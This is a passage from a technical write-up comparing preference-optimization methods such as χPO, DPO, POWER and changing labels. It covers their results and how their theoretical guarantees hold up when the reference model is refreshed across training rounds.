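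χPO did much worse than DPO on pairs from other models and slightly better on pairs from the starting model. This is what its guarantee would suggest, though the starting models differed too (a base model in the first two rows and an instruction-tuned one in the others). POWER without changing labels was close to SimPO in two set-ups and about four points ahead in the other two. The changing labels added between 2 and 4 points throughout.

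### How the guarantees fare when the reference changes

| Method | What the guarantee assumes about the reference | Refresh with the old pairs | Refresh with newly judged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted DPO | It wrote the pairs, and can write whatever the policy can | Fails | Holds for the new round |
| χPO | It wrote the pairs | Fails | Holds for the new round |
| POWER | Nothing, since the loss has no reference | Unchanged | Depends on what the new pairs cover |
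| Changing labels | The starting model is worth preserving | Protects the latest model | Protects the latest model |

The χPO and POWER guarantees also require preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, bounded rewards and a model class that contains the right answer. Both methods are then guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as the best one that the data cover well. Known guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy that training could produce, and no preference dataset for a language model covers them all well.

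A refresh also changes χPO's guarantee. The trained model should never end up much worse than its reference, but the reference is now the latest model, including any damage from earlier rounds. The limit on how much likelier a response can become also compounds across rounds. With β at 0.1, a response can become about 11 times likelier in one round and about 160,000 times likelier after five.

The iterative version of χPO that Huang and colleagues propose avoids this by keeping the original reference in every round, while a second penalty limits how far each round moves from the previous policy. It does not assume Bradley–Terry preferences and can handle circular ones, but its guarantee is weaker. The paper proves that no algorithm can succeed with such general preferences unless the data cover strong competing responses as well as one good policy.
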